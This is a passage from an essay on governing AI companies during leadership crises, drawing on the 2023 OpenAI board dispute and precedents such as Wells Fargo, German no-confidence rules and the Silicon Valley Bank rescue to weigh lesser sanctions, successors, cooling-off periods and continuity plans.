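| A plan to keep services running | Wrongful blocking | Wrongful action, because a crisis costs less | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |

**Sanctions short of dismissal.** During the crisis, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI* (2023) that a board "only has one move", which is to fire the chief executive or not. Because firing is disruptive, a chief executive can bet that the board will not dare. Suppose a chief executive would gain 3 units by misleading the board, lose 100 if dismissed, and lose 10 if denied a bonus. If the directors would dismiss the chief executive only 2% of the time, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the gain. If they would withhold the bonus half the time, the expected penalty is 5, which exceeds the gain.

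Boards and regulators have used such penalties. In September 2016, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, Wells Fargo's independent directors made the chief executive, John Stumpf, give up about $41 million in unvested shares while they investigated. He left about two weeks later, and the bank kept operating. But the press had reported on the sales pressure behind the scandal almost three years earlier, so the board was slow to act even with a lesser sanction available.

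A mild penalty can also fail to change behaviour. In a 2018 settlement with America's securities regulator, Elon Musk agreed to give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive. Within five months the regulator went back to court, accusing him of breaking another term of the settlement. An AI company's board could begin by demanding written answers, then order an independent inquiry, then suspend the leader's authority over releases. Each step would also produce evidence that could help the board justify a dismissal to staff.

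**A named successor.** When McDonald's chief executive died suddenly in April 2004, the board appointed his deputy, Charlie Bell, within hours. A dismissal is harder to prepare for than a death, because the successor may side with the dismissed executive, as Murati did. Directors could ask in advance whether the candidate would serve, though asking could start a rumour.

A leader's successor should not be a main source of the evidence against that leader. Murati supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and then became interim chief executive. Nothing suggests that she wanted the job, but her appointment could have made even good evidence look self-serving. An institution can avoid this by naming two possible successors and choosing the one less involved in the complaint.

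Requiring a successor before any removal prevents a gap in leadership, but unlike merely preparing one, it can also block a removal that a majority wants. The German parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a replacement, so a majority that agrees the chancellor must go can still fail because it cannot agree on who should follow.

German law requires a cooling-off period of 48 hours between a motion of no confidence in the chancellor and the vote. In Britain, shareholders who want to remove a director must normally give the company 28 days' notice, and the director can circulate a written defence. OpenAI limits how quickly its investors can remove directors. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can remove company directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation can refill the seats at once, so the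 investors' power has little effect.

Delay gives honest directors time to find their mistakes, but it also gives others time to interfere. In April 1972, the opposition in West Germany fell two votes short of replacing Chancellor Willy Brandt. Markus Wolf, East Germany's former spy chief, later confirmed that his service had paid one opposition member to withhold his vote.

If OpenAI's directors had announced that Altman's dismissal would take effect after seven days, they would have learned of the staff revolt while they could still explain themselves or change course. Altman would have used the week to campaign, but he campaigned successfully after his dismissal too. A cooling-off period like this works best if the leader loses access to sensitive systems and cannot dismiss witnesses or change the board's membership during it. It is unsuitable when waiting would be dangerous, but a temporary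 hold can stop the dangerous activity while the leader's case proceeds.

American banking regulators can remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct, and can suspend them immediately if the bank or its depositors are at risk. A suspended executive has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. Regulators can therefore act quickly, and a judge from outside the bank can then review the decision.

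Delaware's Court of Chancery can already rule quickly on who validly holds a company's offices, but it doesn't decide whether removing someone was wise. An AI company could appoint a panel to answer one narrow question, such as whether the chief executive had misled the board about a safety test. The panel would need a deadline, since the disputes at Ben & Jerry's have lasted for years. It would also need members whom neither the company nor the government could dismiss, because whoever controlled the panel could decide the result.

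When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, they moved its deposits to a temporary bank, and customers could use all their money again on Monday. An AI company could also plan to keep its services and safety work going through a leadership crisis. It could make a standing agreement with its cloud supplier to keep existing models running, and set aside six months' pay for its safety and security staff.

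Such a plan protects hospitals and other users who had no part in the dispute, and it weakens a leader's claim that nobody else can keep the company alive. If the directors intervene because they consider a particular model dangerous, the plan should keep that model switched off and maintain the older ones. The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank also needed a government guarantee for deposits above the insured limit, and no comparable guarantee exists for an AI service.

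### When each side's argument holds

A faction's power to bring a company down is easiest to defend when the danger is grave and comes mainly from that company, rivals could not soon create the same danger, and no regulator can act in time. The faction also needs evidence that people outside it can check. Without that evidence, they cannot tell justified action from a sincere mistake, or from a hostile faction using safety as a pretext.

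The case against letting one faction bring the organisation down is stronger when several companies have similar models and staff can move between them within days. OpenAI was close to this position in 2023, and Fried and Reiter argue that rivals have since caught up with it or perhaps overtaken it. A board that destroys one of several equal competitors is certain to harm employees and users, but will reduce the danger only slightly, if at all.

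Those conditions could change if AI takes over more of the work. A walkout would then matter less, and control of the model weights and computers would matter more, because a rival cannot hire those away. A board that controlled the weights and computers could stop a project without the staff continuing it elsewhere. If the chief executive controlled them instead, the case for a board power to remove the chief executive would be strongest, but the chief executive could also ignore the board's vote most easily.
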